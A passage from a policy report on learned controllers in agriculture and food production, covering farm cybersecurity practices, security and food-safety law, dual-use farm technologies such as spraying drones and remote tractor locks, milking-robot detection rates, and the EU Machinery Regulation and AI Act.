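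Technicians also need remote access for repairs, and the attackers got in through contractors' access to French refrigeration systems. A farm can switch that connection on only when it asks for help, and off again when the job is done. This requires a phone call each time, which is inconvenient in the middle of the night, but it keeps the connection off for nearly all of the year.

#### Check who sent an update

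Signed updates protect the controller against forged or altered files. The supplier calculates a short digital fingerprint of the update and signs it with a secret key. The controller recalculates the fingerprint and uses the matching public key to check the signature. If an attacker has changed even one character, the check fails and the controller keeps its old software. The signature should cover the model file and the table of limits as well as the program, because changing a maximum temperature from 32 to 42 °C could be as harmful as replacing the whole controller.

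A valid signature shows where an update came from, but not that it is safe. In the attack on the American software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, intruders got into the company's development system, so customers received malicious updates with genuine signatures. A staged release gives some protection, because a company with 40 houses that updates two first still has 38 running the old version.

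CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend regular updates but do not discuss signing them, so a buyer should ask separately whether updates are signed. A buyer also needs to know when updates will end, because a refrigeration unit or a fan can easily outlast its software support. The contract should state the last date for security updates and what the farm can do after that, such as disconnecting the controller from the internet and running it locally.

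The guidance gives more detail on other contract terms. It advises buyers to require a list of a product's software components, to ask whether the product can run without a constant connection to the supplier, and to keep the ability to turn off its AI features. It also recommends that suppliers tell customers when they discover that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. For a farm, that notice could matter more than a report of a security flaw.

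#### Keep the safety layer out of remote reach

If a technician can adjust a safety layer remotely, so can anyone who steals the technician's password. The Canadian pasteuriser criteria described earlier avoid this by giving the food-safety computer no address that another system could use. The equivalent in a broiler house is a temperature switch that people can adjust only at the switch itself. It can still send its status through a one-way connection, so the grower can see it on a phone.

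The drawback is that someone has to visit each house to change the limit, for instance as the birds grow. A company with 40 houses could be tempted to avoid those visits by connecting the switches to the network. A key-operated selector with two fixed settings, one for chicks and one for older birds, would be a better compromise.

The farm can test the arrangement by asking the supplier to try to raise the trigger temperature or turn the layer off from the supplier's most powerful remote account. The arrangement fails if either attempt succeeds.

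CISA and ASD's ACSC also want people involved in important decisions. They advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". For fast processes, human approval cannot replace the independent layer.

#### Keep working offline

The guidance calls for every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The farm should find out before an attack what happens when somebody unplugs the network cable. JBS could shut down all its systems to contain the intrusion, but a poultry farm that did the same might stop its own fans. Labelling the cables that are safe to disconnect and keeping a paper copy of the supplier's phone number are cheap precautions.

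Bircher had a working fallback for his robot but not for his herd records. A printed list of cows due to calve, renewed each week, would have covered the most urgent records. For the full records, Lely recommends a daily backup that alternates between two memory sticks, so that one is always disconnected. Bircher now backs up weekly to an external drive that he unplugs afterwards, so he could lose up to seven days of records. NC State Extension advises farmers to test that they can restore the files, because people often discover that a backup is unreadable only when they need it.

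Insurance helps with the cost of an attack but does not help in the hours after it. One Swiss policy cost 100 francs a year and covered up to 20,000 francs for cleaning infected systems, restoring data and business interruption, but it did not cover ransom payments.

Before restarting a learned controller after a break-in, staff should reload a model, limits and alarm baselines saved before the break-in, since an intruder may have changed any of them. The supplier should leave records from the affected period out of training until somebody has checked them. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell the model's commands from those of a person or another machine.

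### Which security duties cover food

European, American and British law all recognise food as essential, but they place security duties on different companies, and mostly not on farms.

| Regime | Food businesses covered | Size test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | Wholesale distribution, industrial production and processing | Usually 50 or more staff, or both turnover and balance sheet above €10 million | Manage cyber risk, and report significant incidents |
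| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Logistics, wholesale, and large-scale industrial production and processing | None fixed, as governments name each company | Assess all hazards, take resilience measures and report disruptions |
| US incident-reporting law (CIRCIA) | Companies in the food and agriculture sector | Above the federal small-business limit, as proposed in 2024 | Report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 |
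| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | None as a food sector | Not applicable | None specific to food |

NIS2, which the EU adopted in 2022, requires a company to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and, normally, a final report within a month after that. It also requires security measures, including backups, access control and checks on suppliers. Food companies are normally "important" entities, the lower of the directive's two tiers, so authorities investigate them mainly when there is evidence of a problem. Each country writes its own law to carry out the directive, so the details vary.

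The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers other hazards, such as floods, sabotage and power cuts. Governments had until July 2026 to name the companies whose failure would seriously disrupt an essential service. A named company also moves into NIS2's stricter tier, whatever its size.

The US government lists food and agriculture among 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The listing brings advice and coordination, but does not by itself require a farm or factory to secure anything. The reporting duties in the table come from a 2022 law and take effect only through a final CISA rule. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 and later moved its target date for the final version to May 2026, so a company should check whether the rule is in force and whether its scope has changed. Under the proposal, a very large farm could have to report, because the size threshold would apply to farms as well as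 factories.

Britain counts food as critical national infrastructure but left it out of its 2018 cybersecurity regulations, which cover energy, transport, health, water and some digital services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would add data centres and companies that manage other firms' computer systems, but not food. Some food companies could still come under the rules indirectly if they rely on a regulated IT provider.

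NIS2 does not cover an ordinary European farm, because the farm is usually too small and because growing crops or raising animals is not the industrial production and processing that the food category describes. A shop that sells only to the public also appears to be outside that category, even though the refrigeration attack did its damage in shops.

Size thresholds make sense if each company fails separately, because requiring every small farm to employ a security officer would cost more than it saved. They work badly for shared software. Fifty farms that each fall below the limit may all depend on one ventilation supplier, and an attack on that supplier affects all of them. NIS2 covers many larger machinery makers, but its duties concern the maker's own systems and services, not every machine in a customer's barn. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the products themselves, including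 how long a maker must supply security updates, but most of its duties apply only from December 2027, and it will not fix the equipment that farms already own.

Until then, a farm gets most of its protection from its purchase contract. A buyer with one barn has little bargaining power, so a cooperative or insurer that sets common terms for hundreds of members may secure better protection.

### Spraying drones

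Some useful farm products could help a person do deliberate harm without a break-in. Restricting them always has a downside, because nearly everyone affected is a farmer, mechanic or researcher. It helps to compare what someone with bad intentions could do with a product to what they could already do without it.

A spraying drone can treat ground too steep or waterlogged for a tractor, and it keeps the operator away from the chemical. Automatic flight and learned crop detection also let it apply less of it. The same features reduce the skill an attacker would need to release a harmful substance over a chosen place. The attacker would still have to obtain the substance, and separate laws control toxic chemicals and pathogens.

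Two international groups coordinate the export controls. The Australia Group, which works to keep trade from contributing to chemical and biological weapons, lists certain spraying and fogging systems for aircraft and drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime lists drones that can fly autonomously, or beyond the operator's sight, and that carry an aerosol dispenser of more than 20 litres, and its notes include crop pesticides as an example of an aerosol. Many large farm drones now have tanks of 40 litres or more, so an ordinary agricultural model may need an export licence. Member countries put these lists into national law, and an exporter has to check the current version for each model.

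A licence requirement lets a government ask who the customer is and where the drone will go before deciding whether to allow the sale. The controls do little about domestic sales or second-hand machines. China, which makes much of the world's supply, belongs to neither group and applies its own rules. Checks on buyers therefore work best when dealers make them too, for example by asking why someone with no farm wants a 40-litre sprayer. Flight logs can help investigators afterwards, but a determined owner may be able to disable them.

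There is little public evidence that anyone has used a farm drone to spread a harmful substance. In the best-known conversions, Ukrainian forces have used heavy agricultural drones to carry munitions rather than to spray. The harm that broad restrictions do to farming is better documented. In September 2001, US authorities briefly grounded crop-dusting aircraft several times because they feared an attack. No such attack followed, and farmers lost working days during the season. A rule aimed at large systems and at buyers without a clear purpose would do less damage to farming than a general ban, and would probably provide nearly as much security.

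### Disabling tractors from a distance

In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine. Some of it travelled more than 1,000 km to Chechnya, where the thieves found somebody had locked the machines remotely. The account came from an unnamed Ukrainian businessman, who also said the thieves were looking for help to get around the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

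The lock reduced the value of the theft, and any owner whose tractor is stolen would welcome the same feature. But a supplier that can disable one stolen combine may be able to disable every combine it has sold. Someone who stole the supplier's credentials, a government that put pressure on the supplier, or an employee who entered the wrong region by mistake could stop machines across a whole country during harvest. The Melitopol case shows only that a lock can work as intended on a small number of machines. There is no comparable public case of an attacker using one against working farms.

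The design of the lock therefore matters more than whether it exists. A sensible lock would prevent a parked machine from starting but never stop a moving one. Two people at the supplier would have to approve each use, and the system would refuse more than a few locks a day without further review. The owner would see a log of every remote command and could appeal to a named person if the supplier made a mistake. An emergency code would protect the owner against a wrongful lock, although a thief might force the owner to reveal it.

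Farmers who campaign for a right to repair also want access to the software, so that they or an independent mechanic can fix a machine during harvest without waiting for the dealer. Independent researchers need access to find weaknesses, and Claroty's work on refrigeration, for example, gave owners a warning. Makers reply that the same access would let people remove emission controls and safety limits. Both sides have a point, but diagnosis and ordinary repair rarely require the power to issue remote commands or sign updates, so a maker can allow access for repair while still restricting those powers.

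### Crop-disease models and maps of weak points

A disease model predicts where an infection is likely to appear from weather, crop variety and recent reports. Farmers use these forecasts to time their spraying or skip unnecessary treatments. In principle, someone who wanted to damage a harvest could use the same forecasts to find where crops are most vulnerable.

A disease-forecasting model would probably give an attacker little extra help. Weather records, planting statistics and lists of susceptible varieties are already public in many countries, and an attacker would still need to obtain a pathogen. The model's errors would mislead an attacker as much as a farmer, and the crop-mapping tests showed that such errors can be large outside the places and seasons in the training data. Several states studied anti-crop weapons during the Cold War, but there is no well-known case of anyone using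 a disease-forecasting model to attack crops.

Keeping the models closed would do definite harm. When wheat blast, a fungal disease, reached Bangladesh in 2016, scientists put genetic data on the fungus online, and researchers in several countries helped trace the outbreak to South America. Poor growers would lose most from restrictions, because they depend on public forecasts and cannot afford private ones.

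Maps of technical weak points deserve more caution than disease forecasts. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents stay useful to attackers for a long time, and that collecting operating data in one place could help someone plan a more targeted attack. The same applies to a supplier's records of which farms run which controller, and few people outside the supplier and the farms have a good reason to see them.

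The level of detail can therefore depend on how the data will be used. A public disease map can show risk by district, while a grower sees the forecast for their own fields and a plant-health agency sees the underlying reports. For controllers, a supplier can publish how many units still need a security fix and contact the owners privately. Techniques de l'Ingénieur mentions several thousand refrigeration control interfaces that researchers found open to the internet. Publishing a total like that warns the industry without identifying the shops. Researchers who need farm-level records can apply for them under their own names, and the supplier can log what they download. The log lets the supplier notice when one account copies records for every farm in the country, though it will not stop someone who lies on the application form.

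## What food-safety law requires

The cybersecurity laws described above leave out most farms and many shops. Food-safety law covers nearly every plant that turns crops, milk or animals into food, but it contains almost nothing about learned controllers. Whatever technology it uses, a plant must work out what could make its food unsafe, show that its controls prevent this, and keep records.

### Hazard analysis and critical control points

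Testing finished food is a poor way to find rare contamination. If one pack in 1,000 is contaminated, a plant that tests 60 random packs will miss the problem 94% of the time. In the 1960s the food company Pillsbury, working with NASA and the US Army on food for astronauts, concentrated instead on controlling each step of production. The resulting method, hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), now has seven internationally agreed principles. On a line that cooks chicken strips, they might work like this:

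1. List the hazards. Raw chicken often carries *Salmonella*.
2. Find the critical control points, the steps that must work if the food is to be safe. Here it is the oven, because no later step kills the bacteria.
3. Set a critical limit. The centre of every strip must reach 74 °C.
4. Monitor the limit, for example by probing the thickest strips every 15 minutes.
5. Decide in advance what to do if the food misses the limit. Staff might hold everything cooked since the last good reading, then recook it or throw it away.
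6. Validate and verify. Validation provides the evidence that 74 °C kills enough *Salmonella* and that this oven gets the thickest strip that hot. Verification is the routine checking afterwards, such as comparing the probe with a reference thermometer.
7. Keep records of all this.

### The duties in three laws

The FDA's rule for most processed food is *Current Good Manufacturing Practice, Hazard Analysis, and Risk-Based Preventive Controls* (2015), Part 117 of Title 21 in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of US federal regulations. Seafood, juice and low-acid canned food have their own rules. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, enforces *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), Part 417 of Title 9, in meat and poultry plants.

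In the EU, Article 5 of Regulation 852/2004 requires food businesses to maintain "a permanent procedure or procedures based on the HACCP principles". Britain kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU.

| Duty | Part 117, most US processed food | Part 417, US meat and poultry | EU Regulation 852/2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Before the plan starts or, where a plant needs production runs to show that a control works, normally within 90 days of first production | Repeated tests of the limits, monitoring and corrective actions once the plan is written | Not named in Article 5, though European Commission guidance expects it |
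| Monitoring | Often enough to show that staff apply the control consistently | At the frequency stated in the plan | "Effective monitoring procedures" |
| Corrective action | Fix the problem, assess all affected food and keep unsafe food off the market | The same, and find and remove the cause | Actions set in advance for a loss of control |
| Verification | Instrument calibration, and a review of monitoring records normally within seven working days | Instrument calibration, direct observation, and a review of records before shipping | Regular checks that the measures work |
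| Review of the plan | Every three years and after certain changes | Every year and after certain changes | After any modification |

Part 117 defines validation as evidence that a control, "when properly implemented, is capable of effectively controlling the identified hazards". That definition can apply to a neural network as well as a thermometer. Both American rules require someone with food-safety training or suitable experience to oversee the plan, but neither requires anyone to know how to test a model.

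### A learned model in three positions

A plant's duties depend less on how a model works than on what the plant uses it for.

#### Predicting a hazard

Suppose a mill uses a model to predict from the weather which loads of maize may contain aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce. The mill might cite the predictions in its hazard analysis to show that aflatoxin is unlikely in a region. The model then supports the analysis but is not a control measure, so the validation duty does not clearly apply to it. Part 117 still requires the mill to base its analysis on "experience, illness data, scientific reports, and other information", and an untested prediction would be weak support.

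If the model also decides which loads the mill tests, it becomes part of the control, and the mill has to validate it with evidence that testing only the selected loads still catches the contaminated ones. The mill could get this evidence by testing a random sample of the loads the model did not select.

The mill must reanalyse its plan when it learns of "new information about potential hazards associated with the food", which could include a drought that favours the mould. An inspector could ask the mill for its written hazard analysis. In a meat plant, an inspector could also ask for "all supporting documentation", so the plant should be able to produce the study behind a prediction it relied on.

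#### Measuring against a critical limit

On the chicken line, an infrared camera might measure the surface temperature of each strip while a model estimates the temperature at its centre. Together, the camera and model are probably a process-monitoring instrument under Part 417, which defines one as a device "used to indicate conditions during processing at a critical control point". Part 117 requires instruments that control the growth of microorganisms to be "accurate and precise". The plant would therefore have to validate the estimate against a probe in the centre of real strips, then keep repeating the comparison as calibration.

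An estimate needs a margin. If its errors have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.5 °C and average zero, the plant can limit the chance of accepting a strip that is just short of 74 °C to 1% by setting

$$T_{\text{accept}}=74+2.33\,\sigma\approx77.5\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

Suppose a new supplier cuts the chicken thicker, and the model's temperature estimates become 2 °C too high. The chance of accepting the same undercooked strip rises from 1% to 16%. This is distribution shift, and the meat rule happens to cover its cause, since changes in "raw materials or source of raw materials" are among the events that require reassessment.

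Inspectors can ask for a plant's actual readings. FSIS's *Recordkeeping* (2020), a training presentation, tells them to check whether the plant's records contain "actual values or observations obtained during monitoring". It is unclear whether a model's estimate counts as an actual value, because the rule is based on the assumption that an instrument measures what it reports. A careful plant would store the camera reading, the estimate, the time and the model version together. Part 417 allows computer records if the plant protects the integrity of the data and signatures.

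#### Adjusting a process

A learned controller might instead set the oven's temperature and belt speed, while an ordinary probe checks the critical limit. The plant then has to validate the cooking process across every combination of settings the controller may choose, but does not have to explain how the controller chooses them.

The combinations matter because bacteria die much more slowly when the food is slightly cooler. Food scientists express the killing rate relative to a reference temperature as

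$$L=10^{(T-T_{\text{ref}})/z}$$

where $z$ is the rise in temperature that makes killing ten times faster. Suppose $z$ is 7 °C, and a controller saves energy by holding the food 3 °C cooler. The killing rate falls to 37% of its former value. If the controller slows the belt to hold the food 20% longer, the total effect is still only 45% of what the plant validated. Part 117 allows for this by letting a plant define its limit as a "combination of values", so the plan can specify a minimum time for each temperature.

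Widening the controller's permitted range would require new validation, but replacing the model within the same range might not, at least in the United States, because the validated process has not changed. An inspector could ask for the study supporting the range, the probe readings and the records of corrective actions. These documents will show if the controller often runs close to the limit.

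The pasteuriser computer criteria described earlier are the strict exception to this flexible approach, because they specify the program itself.

### What the rules do not ask for

None of the three laws mentions testing a model across seasons or sites, stating its operating envelope, or giving notice when it is updated, though general duties cover part of each.

| Practice | Nearest general duty | What that duty leaves open |
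|---|---|---|
| Testing across seasons | Part 117 tells plants to consider weather-related hazards, such as changing levels of natural toxins | A control can pass validation in a single season |
| Testing across sites | Both American rules require a hazard analysis for the particular plant | A supplier need not have tested the model anywhere else |
| A stated operating envelope | Critical limits, including combinations of values | These describe safe food, not the conditions in which a model is reliable |
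| Notice of a model update | All three laws require a review after relevant changes | The plant may not know about the update, and has no general duty to tell the authorities |

Part 117 sets a 90-day deadline for validation, and a plant may finish sooner. A plant that starts cooking in October could therefore finish by January, before its model has been used on a summer's deliveries. A strict inspector might argue that evidence from one season cannot show that a control works all year. The definition of validation would support that argument, but the rule does not explicitly require evidence from every season.

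The three laws differ on which updates require a new review. Part 117 requires new validation when a change to a control "could impact" whether it works, and reanalysis when a significant change in the plant's activities creates "a reasonable potential for a new hazard" or significantly increases a known one. The plant must generally complete the reanalysis before the change takes effect. Part 417, the meat rule, covers changes that could affect the hazard analysis or alter the plan, including changes in "processing methods or systems". eCFR's *Validation, Verification, Reassessment*, a copy of that section current to August 2026, has the same list.

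The European wording is the broadest. A business must review its procedures when it makes "any modification" in "the product, process, or any step", whether or not the change is significant. Retraining a model that decides which strips to reject seems to count as a modification, though there is no well-known court decision on this.

All these duties fall on the plant. The three laws do not require a supplier that updates a model remotely to tell its customers, so a plant could miss a required review because it did not know the model had changed. The contract has to address this, for instance by requiring the plant's written approval before any update.

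FSIS's *Validation Verification Reassessment* (2020) has inspectors ask whether a change has occurred that could affect the plan and whether the plant reassessed the plan. A directive, FSIS (2020), tells them to check the hazard analysis each quarter and whenever a plant adds or removes a critical control point. An inspector who asks these questions may learn about a new model, but only if the staff know about it and consider it a change. FSIS also asks companies to notify it of new technology that could affect product safety or inspection. That process suits the first installation of a learned system better than later updates.

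Part 117 requires records "as detailed as necessary to provide history of work performed", and an inspector could reasonably expect them to show which model was running. For at least two years after a plant stops using equipment, it must also keep its studies of whether that equipment was adequate. If a model counts as equipment, the plant should have to keep the model's test results for the same period.

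Part 117 also does not require validation of some learned systems. A camera that checks each pack for the right allergen label is a food allergen control, which the rule exempts from validation even though undeclared allergens are a leading cause of food recalls in the United States. Sanitation controls are also exempt, so a plant could use an unvalidated model to decide when to clean a slicer. The plant still has to monitor and verify such controls as appropriate, and testing the model first would be sensible even if the law doesn't require it.

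### How far farms fall outside

The hazard-plan duties mostly do not apply to farming. Article 5 of the EU regulation exempts primary production, which includes growing crops, raising animals and milking. Farmers must instead follow general hygiene rules and keep certain records, such as those of the pesticides and veterinary medicines they use. The validation and reanalysis duties in Part 117 do not apply to activities within its legal definition of a farm, which can include sorting and packing. These duties may therefore not apply to an optical grader in a farm's own apple shed, although they apply to the same machine in a factory that slices apples.

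In the United States, a produce safety rule covers the growing and handling of many fruits and vegetables, and a separate rule covers egg producers with at least 3,000 hens. Neither requires a farm to validate a machine-learning controller for irrigation or ventilation.

Food law can still affect the use of a farm controller through rules on the food it helps produce. Lettuce with too much pesticide residue is illegal regardless of how the sprayer was controlled. Part 417 also requires slaughterhouses to consider hazards that arise "before, during, and after entry into the establishment". If a learned system decides which farm animals receive medicine, a slaughterhouse that buys them may therefore want evidence of how the system ensures that drug residues have cleared, but Part 417 does not require the farmer to have that evidence.

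### Milking robots and abnormal milk

Milking is an exception on both sides of the Atlantic, and the law lets a machine check for abnormal milk. An infected udder can produce milk with clots or blood in it, which people should not drink. A European directive of 1989 required the milker to look at each cow's milk before milking her. A robot works without a milker to do this, so the rule had to change before farmers could leave one to work alone.

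The current EU rule, in Regulation 853/2004, requires milk from each animal to be checked for visible or measurable abnormalities "by the milker or a method achieving similar results", and bars abnormal milk from human consumption. The rule does not specify how a robot should check milk, which has let manufacturers combine measures of colour, electrical conductivity and other signs. It also gives no figure for how well a milker performs, so "similar results" has no numerical definition.

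In the United States, Appendix Q of the *Pasteurized Milk Ordinance* covers automatic milking. The robot must be able to identify and discard milk from animals producing abnormal milk, and to keep it apart from milk for sale. Like the EU rule, the appendix states the required result but does not appear to set a minimum detection rate.

ISO 20966, a voluntary international standard published in 2007 for automatic milking installations, gives target figures for detecting abnormal milk and example methods for testing how well a robot does so. Published accounts of the targets vary slightly, but dairy researchers commonly use a target of flagging at least 80% of abnormal milkings (sensitivity) and leaving at least 99% of normal milkings unflagged (specificity).

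#### What a flag means

As in the earlier example of a milking robot on a healthier farm, false flags can outnumber correct ones when abnormal milk is rare. If 1% of milkings are abnormal, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.80}{0.01\times0.80+0.99\times0.01}\approx0.45$$

Out of 10,000 milkings, 100 are abnormal and the robot flags 80 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 normal ones. Only 80 of the 179 flags, or about 45%, are right, and 20 abnormal milkings go undetected.

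A robot that milks 150 times a day would raise between two and three flags a day and miss an abnormal milking about every three days. With the 95% specificity in the earlier example, it would raise almost nine flags a day, so a small drop in specificity gives the person who checks the cows much more work. In a 2010 review, Henk Hogeveen and colleagues found no published detection system that met both targets under realistic conditions. Newer robots may do better, but a buyer should ask for both figures, measured on farms that did not supply the training data.

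A farmer could waste less milk by treating flags as advice and letting flagged milk into the tank until someone has looked at the cow. That would save the 99 normal milkings in the example but let in some of the 80 abnormal ones, which the EU rule forbids. Discarding all the flagged milk means losing less than 2% of milkings.

#### The second check

The legal standard for the robot can be vague partly because other safeguards follow. Processors pasteurise most milk, and laboratories test milk from each farm's tank for somatic cells, which increase when udders are infected. The EU limit is an average of 400,000 cells per millilitre, and the American limit for cows is 750,000.

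The tank test is useful for spotting a herd-wide problem but not a single missed cow. Suppose 59 cows give milk with 200,000 cells per millilitre, and one infected cow gives the same amount with 2 million. The tank averages 230,000, well below either limit. Seven of the 60 cows would have to be infected at this level to push the average above 400,000. A farm whose detector misses one abnormal milking every few days could therefore pass the tank test indefinitely.

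The law on milking is a workable pattern for regulating other learned controllers. It specifies the required result, uses an existing human practice as the benchmark, and keeps an independent test later in the production chain. This approach suits milk because any milk accepted by mistake is usually diluted and then heated. It would be much riskier for a model that classifies ready-to-eat food as safe just before it leaves the factory.

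### What advisers recommend, and what regulators have done

In *Artificial Intelligence for Food Safety*, published by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), van Meer, van der Velden and Takeuchi (2025) review research up to April 2024 for food-safety authorities, not manufacturers. They advise an authority to start from a specific problem, check whether its data are good enough, and keep people in charge of the results, and they warn against using AI prematurely. This advice is sensible for an agency choosing which imports to inspect, but it gives a plant little help in validating a learned oven controller.

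The Science Council, an independent panel that advises Britain's Food Standards Agency (FSA), offers advice for businesses in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* (2025). The report's main evidence was a one-day workshop in June 2025, where 43 people from companies, regulators and universities discussed four hypothetical uses, including disease detection in slaughterhouses. The council notes that little evidence yet exists from large-scale industrial use.

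The council makes six recommendations to the agency:

- publish guidance for food businesses on responsible use
- monitor how businesses adopt AI and what effects it has
- promote better data and common data standards
- support test standards and an industry code of practice
- work with other regulators
- commission research on how staff behave when they work with AI

The FSA Science Council's detailed advice addresses several gaps in the law. The Council states that "one-off validation is not sufficient" for systems that learn from new data, and names undocumented model updates as a problem the FSA should watch for. It wants suppliers to validate their tools on real business data, and it wants contracts to assign responsibility for updates. It also recommends logs that separate a model's outputs from people's decisions, which would help a business show that it had taken proper care if something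 went wrong.

The council also says that people should make all safety-critical decisions and that AI should only support those decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out milking robots that discard milk on their own, which EU law has accepted for years, and cameras that reject undercooked strips faster than a person could inspect them. A more practical reading is that people choose and validate the limits, a machine applies them, and a named person remains accountable.

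The council concluded that existing British food law is "sufficiently robust" and needs no immediate change. That is a fair view of who is responsible, since a business cannot blame its software for unsafe food, but it is less convincing about timing. If a model slowly becomes less accurate while the recipe, equipment and software stay the same, no change prompts a review. Routine checks may find the problem, but if they miss it, Part 117 may not require a reanalysis until the next three-yearly review, and by then the plant may have sold some of the food.

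Regulators have so far done more to use AI than to write rules for it. The FAO review includes examples from authorities in Ireland, Italy, Singapore, Britain and the United States, including a system that helps choose which imports to sample. As of mid-2026, the American hazard-plan rules set no specific requirements for learned models. The kind of FSA guidance that the council recommended in October 2025 is still hard to find. For now, a plant that installs a learned controller has to write its own rules for testing and updating it, and persuade its inspector that those rules satisfy the general duties.

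## What machinery, AI and worker-safety law requires

Some of the laws that protect people working near machines deal with learned controllers more directly than food-safety law does. The European Union's new machinery rules explicitly mention machine learning. California still enforces a rule, older than satellite guidance, that requires a person at the controls of almost every moving farm machine.

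### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers most powered machines sold in the EU, including milking robots, field robots and food-processing lines. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III, write technical documentation and attach the CE mark. The requirements protect people first and, where appropriate, domestic animals and property.

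Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. For a short list of products, an independent organisation called a notified body must examine either the design or the manufacturer's quality system. Two entries on that list cover safety components, and systems built into a machine, that ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A safety function reduces a risk, for example by stopping a robot when a person is in its path.

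A learned model that does another job does not trigger this check. For example, a milking robot might use a learned model to find the teats and a separate force limit to protect the farmer's hand from the arm. Designers therefore have both a legal and an engineering reason to place a learned controller beneath a simpler safety layer.

Keeping machine learning out of the safety function is harder for a field robot. A laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive bumper can stop the robot without machine learning, but the scanner may also stop it for tall grass, and a bumper works only at low speed. Makers therefore want cameras and neural networks that can tell people from plants. If the robot relies on the network to stop for people, the network performs the safety function.

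### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Developers usually train a person detector before sale and then freeze it. On the narrow reading, only a system that keeps learning after sale evolves, so a frozen detector is outside the two entries. On the broad reading, the entries include any safety function learned through training.

The wording and its history favour the narrow reading. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed AI systems that ensure safety functions and did not mention evolution. The final text added the narrower phrase. Annex III also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour, which makes most sense if the behaviour can change after sale.

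The purpose of the check favours the broad reading. The recitals, which explain the regulation's aims, justify the check on the grounds that such systems depend on data and are opaque, and both are true of a frozen network. Few manufacturers would sell a safety device that keeps changing its own behaviour, so under the narrow reading the two entries would cover almost no products. Courts have not settled the question, and a manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading risks disagreement from an authority.

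The practical difference also depends on how the manufacturer sells the detector, because another part of the list covers separate devices that detect people.

| Learned person detector | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, built into the maker's own robot | The maker may assess it alone | Notified body |
| Frozen, sold separately as a safety component | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements | Notified body |
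| Keeps learning after sale | Notified body | Notified body |

Harmonised standards are European standards that give a manufacturer a legal presumption of compliance once the EU publishes a reference to them.

The narrow reading probably still excludes a frozen model that its supplier retrains every winter, because the model does not change by itself. If a notified body approved the original design, however, the manufacturer must inform that body of changes that could affect compliance. A dealer who alters safety software in a way the manufacturer did not plan can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

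### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk if the product must undergo third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The dispute over self-evolving behaviour therefore affects the AI Act as well as the Machinery Regulation. If a person detector with a frozen model needs no assessment by a notified body under the Machinery Regulation, the AI Act's high-risk requirements may not apply to it either.

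The AI Act originally listed machinery in Section A of its Annex I, so the Act's requirements would have applied to machines directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to Section B, where almost none of the Act applies directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation), which must apply by 2 August 2028.

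The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It must also reflect the duties to keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. These requirements do not include the AI Act's separate duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, so they are aimed at manufacturers more than at farms.

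#### The case for the move and the case against it

Manufacturers wanted to avoid assessing the same machine under two laws. Bracy, in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, reports that Germany pushed hard to limit the AI Act's effect on industry and that the trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine.

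The burden was probably smaller than the phrase "double assessment" suggests. The European Union acknowledges in the amending regulation's recitals that the AI Act already let companies address AI risks through their existing risk and quality systems. But companies would still have had to follow two sets of requirements, and the standards for the AI Act were late.

The consumer organisation BEUC told Bracy that the wider package removed critical AI systems from the rules and allowed later acts to weaken existing safeguards. KAN, which represents occupational safety interests in German standard-setting, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

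The regulation that moved machinery to Section B also postponed the AI Act's requirements for all AI in products to 2 August 2028. Critics are right that this leaves a gap, but machinery would have had to wait even if it had stayed in Section A. The move does add the risk that the delegated act will be late or weak. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the act and can extend that by another two, so the Commission would need to adopt it by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. If the Commission misses the deadline, the AI Act's own requirements do not automatically apply to machinery instead.

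#### What applies in the meantime

The 2006 directive applies until 20 January 2027. It does not mention machine learning, but it requires control systems to be safe and reliable. After that date, the Machinery Regulation adds several requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy:

- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space.
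- The machine must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

Autonomous mobile machines must meet further requirements whether or not they use machine learning. They need either an enclosed, protected working area or devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. A supervisor must also be able to stop them remotely.

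If sensor data control a machine's safety-related operations, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and the data, testing and validation behind it. This requirement applies however "self-evolving" is interpreted. A buyer has no general right to see the whole file, but can ask for a summary of the tests as a condition of purchase.

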